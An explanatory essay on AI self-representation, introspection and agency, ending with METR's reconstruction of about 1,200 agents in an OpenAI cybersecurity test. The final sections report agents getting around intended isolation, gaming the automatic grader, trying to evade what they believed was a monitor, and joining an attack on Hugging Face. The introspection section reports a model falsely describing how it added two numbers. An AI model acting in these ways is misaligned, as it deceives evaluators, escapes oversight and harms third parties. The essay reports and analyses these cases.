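In 2025 Vafa's group trained a network to predict the orbits of planets accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. This shows that good predictions don't guarantee a coherent internal map. The network was small and narrowly trained, though, so large models may still have one.

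### A shared workspace

Researchers at Anthropic have looked for something like a centre in large commercial models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) starts from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel. According to the theory, a person becomes aware of information when it enters a shared space that the other processes can read, and can then use it in many ways, including in speech and deliberate reasoning.

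The researchers looked for patterns of activation that a model could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activations would affect the model's tendency to produce each token, either immediately or later in the text. They then averaged the result over a thousand texts. In simplified form, the average is

*J* = E[∂*h*₂/∂*h*₁]

where *h*₁ is the activations at the layer under study, *h*₂ is the activations at the last layer, which determine the next token, and E stands for the average. A pattern that leads to the word "orange" only in one sentence about juice has little average effect. A pattern that makes "orange" more likely in many settings has a large one.

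This gives one pattern for each token. Only about 25 are meaningfully active at a time, and the researchers call the combinations of these few patterns the J-space. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. In one trial, they told a model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The pattern for "nine" appeared in the middle of the network and the pattern for "seven" in later layers, though the model wrote neither word.

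To test whether these patterns affect output, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, to think of a sport and name it. Just before the answer, the pattern for "soccer" was strong. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the soccer and rugby patterns and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby". For example, if the activations had contained 8 units of the soccer pattern and 1 of the rugby pattern, the swap would have left 1 unit of soccer and 8 of rugby.

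They repeated the swap across 14 categories. They also split the model's full representation of each concept into the parts inside and outside the J-space, then swapped each part separately at equal strength.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new word reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The patterns for the two words | 88% |
| The part of the full representation inside the J-space | 59% |
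| The part outside it | 5% |

The part inside the J-space made up only 6–7% of the representation's variance. The part outside it had a small effect, which disappeared when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

These swaps alone could fit the talk-only system that Ismael attributed to Dennett, because they changed only what the model said it was thinking of. Two other results suggest that the J-space has a wider role. When the researchers suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its conduct then improved even without interruptions, and removing the new patterns from the J-space largely reversed the improvement.

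The J-space is plausibly a centre of control, because it combines information and many later steps draw on it. It is less clearly a map, because the researchers can read only a short list of words from it, and a list has no layout. Some of the words seem to mark a position. The patterns for "halfway" and "done" appeared while Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, and those for "fake" and "fictional" appeared during some safety tests. This is a hint of self-location, but it doesn't show that the model places itself on a fixed layout and works out a course from there.

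Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that language models have the whole architecture the theory attributes to the brain. They found no clearly separate input processors, and information passes through the layers once instead of circulating. They also take no position on whether the models have subjective experience. Their method is approximate, and its basic form misses concepts that take more than one token to express.

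Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists who developed the brain theory, examine the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They say that the study was still changing while they wrote their commentary, partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an article that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has experiences.

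### Do models know their own states?

A system can contain information about itself without being able to use it. Researchers can test for this by planting a concept in a model's activations and asking the model whether it detects anything unusual. In a 2025 study by Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings. It almost never reported one when the researchers had planted nothing.

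Gurnee and colleagues report success in most trials when they planted a J-space pattern in the user's message. For example, the model did not name "lightning" until the point in its reply where it said what it had detected. Their task was probably easier, because the answer seems to have begun with a ready-made claim to have detected a thought, which left the model only to name it.

Another approach tests whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained Llama 70B to predict what it would do in imagined situations. They trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on records of Llama's behaviour. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly about 49% of the time, compared with about 32% for GPT-4o. This suggests that Llama was using information that its past behaviour doesn't reveal. However, the advantage held only for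 simple tasks.

Models can also give false accounts of themselves. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the 1. The researchers had found no such procedure in its activations. Like P.S. explaining the shovel, the model gave a plausible explanation that didn't match the cause. It still got the sum right, so the inaccurate account didn't harm the calculation.

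### Which unit is the agent?

People speak of Claude or ChatGPT as one individual, but the same trained network may be running thousands of conversations at once. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), asks which thing a user is talking to. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists his four candidates:

- the model, meaning the trained network considered in the abstract
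- a hardware instance, meaning a copy running on a particular machine
- a virtual instance, which can persist while the machines behind it change
- a thread, which is roughly the series of hardware instances that serve one conversation

*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares the virtual instance to an online shopping cart. The shop may use machines around the world to store the cart, but a customer can put a book in it today and find it there tomorrow.

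Chalmers concludes that the user is talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. "Quasi" means that we can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it really does. Congdon objects that this account covers the mechanics of the conversation but leaves out what it is like to take part in it.

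On control, the intervention test supports Chalmers. Suppose a user planning a holiday says she can spend £400. If the company moves her conversation to another machine, the next suggestion stays much the same. If someone changes the figure in the stored conversation to £4,000, the assistant suggests more expensive hotels, but only to her. Retraining the network could change the suggestions in every conversation. The stored conversation therefore records this particular assistant's situation, though it has no effect until a network reads it, just as a chart has no effect until someone reads it.

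Other philosophers draw the boundary differently. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the character a user talks to is real and doesn't belong to any one network. It arises in the conversation, and the user and one or more models sustain it together. Jonathan Birch has discussed an opposing idea, which he calls the shoggoth hypothesis, that a single persisting subject underlies all the characters a network plays. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* presents both kinds of view as accounts of whose welfare would matter. That question depends on where experience is, if there is any, and the intervention test can't answer it.

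Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet the main philosophical conditions for having internal representations, but they find the evidence on whether models have stable dispositions to act inconclusive. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Murray Shanahan treats a simple chatbot's apparent goals as role play. He suggests that a longer life and a persistent memory would reduce the difference between playing a self and having one. Many companies now add such memory with a program built around the model.

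### A written plan as a chart

This kind of program sends the model a task and the results so far. The model replies with a command, such as one to open a file, and the program carries it out and sends back the result. The cycle repeats, much like the one aboard Ismael's ship. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the program often keeps notes in a file.

Suppose the task is to translate a 40-chapter manual, and the file lists the chapters with a tick beside each finished one. The list is a fixed layout, and the ticks mark the system's position in the task. If chapters 1 to 23 have ticks, a new run of the model will begin at chapter 24, even though it has no other record of the earlier work. If someone falsely ticks the next ten chapters, it will begin at chapter 34. A different model would probably do the same, just as a ship keeps its course when one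 plotter replaces another.

A file can also look like a plan without controlling anything. If the model always chooses its next chapter by checking the folder of finished translations, and updates the list only afterwards, the list is a log, and the false ticks won't change which chapter the model translates. If the model uses both the list and the folder, the false ticks may affect its choices only until it detects the missing chapters.

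For a task like this, it makes most sense to treat the model, the program and the file together as the agent. The file keeps the work on course when one conversation ends and another begins. When several agents share a file, it is less clear how many agents there are.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a shared place to leave messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses these messages and files, along with about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, to reconstruct how the agents coordinated. About 95% of the agents were copies of one research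 model.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to deceive its automatic grader. All the agents downloaded software from the same store, where any of them could create a folder whose name the others could see. On the evening of 8 July, one agent used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Each message stayed where an agent had left it and prompted others to reply, so this message board was an example of marker-based stigmergy.

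Some of the board's conventions spread without anyone directing them. On 9 July an agent created a folder as a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent found the main list too crowded and created its own mailbox, apparently without having seen the first. A third agent made one about eight hours after that, and within about seven minutes a fourth had inspected it and copied the idea. The fourth agent wrote in its reasoning that a mailbox would give it a shorter list to read, a kind of purpose that a termite does not need in order to add a pellet to a bump.

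Other coordination came from plans. About ten hours after the board began, the first agent to use it handed its work to a newcomer with the same task and much more time left, posting a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer's reasoning shows that it skipped one line of research because it had read in the file that its predecessor had already done it. So the written record affected what a different agent did, as the list of chapters would. Messages on the board also survived when a fault reset an agent's workspace and erased its recent memory, and some agents seem to have kept backups of their notes there.

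The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. METR estimates that the newcomer issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents sampled at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be between about 17% and 48%.

Agents also developed rules for shared files. A file could have an owner, and "HOLD" was a request that others not change it. In one case, an owner stopped responding and a file it looked after disappeared. A teammate checked what the team had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file from its own copy. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when it received none.

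### Common plan or local imitation?

The evidence shows both common plans and local imitation, at different scales. Small teams had owners, agreed decisions and records that their members consulted. Across the whole board, agents mostly chose their own work. On 11 July, after one agent posted a promising result, the share of agents taking part in an attack on the company Hugging Face rose within hours from about 20% to over 90%. METR had AI tools classify why 100 agents had joined during the busiest hour. Only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 sought information about the grader. Coordinators then directed many agents to particular parts of the work.

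Some of the agreement between agents may arise without planning or imitation. Copies of one model with similar tasks are likely to have similar ideas, as the two separate inventions of the mailbox suggest. METR noticed that agents seemed to immediately understand messages that looked too short to make sense, and suggests that they shared context because they were instances of the same or similar models.

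The agents also shared a false belief (or quasi-belief, in Chalmers's terms). They concluded from a research paper about the test that the grader would read the records of their work. OpenAI had set up no such check, yet hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round it. They were acting on their mistaken picture of the test. This doesn't show that the board was in control, though, because agents could have taken the same idea from the paper separately.

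A false forecast on the board comes closer to an intervention test. One agent noticed the interval between two waves of resets, predicted another wave and warned others, who hurried their plans. No reset came at the predicted time. The warning changed what some agents did while their surroundings stayed the same, but this does not show that one shared map steered all of them.

The board as a whole seems to have had no such map. By the evening of 9 July the list of entries was already 14 megabytes long, and no procedure combined the messages into one account of the situation or one official decision. The board was more like a market with some well-organised firms in it than like a single company. A few agents did act for the group by running experiments whose results would help others but which were likely to ruin their own tasks, sometimes after a coordinator had pressed them to. This resembles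 Ismael's dynamical unity, but the command came from particular agents and not from a collective voice.

METR's evidence could make the group look more organised than it was. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records. They found that these tools made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were describing. The agents wrote about teams, deadlines and owners, and the tools could have taken this language too literally.

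Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process ended their runs. They included all eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity on the board then fell sharply, but so many other agents had stopped at the same time that the fall doesn't show how much the group depended on its coordinators. Researchers could test this by running a harmless version of the task, changing only the coordinators' assignments and counting how many other agents change course.
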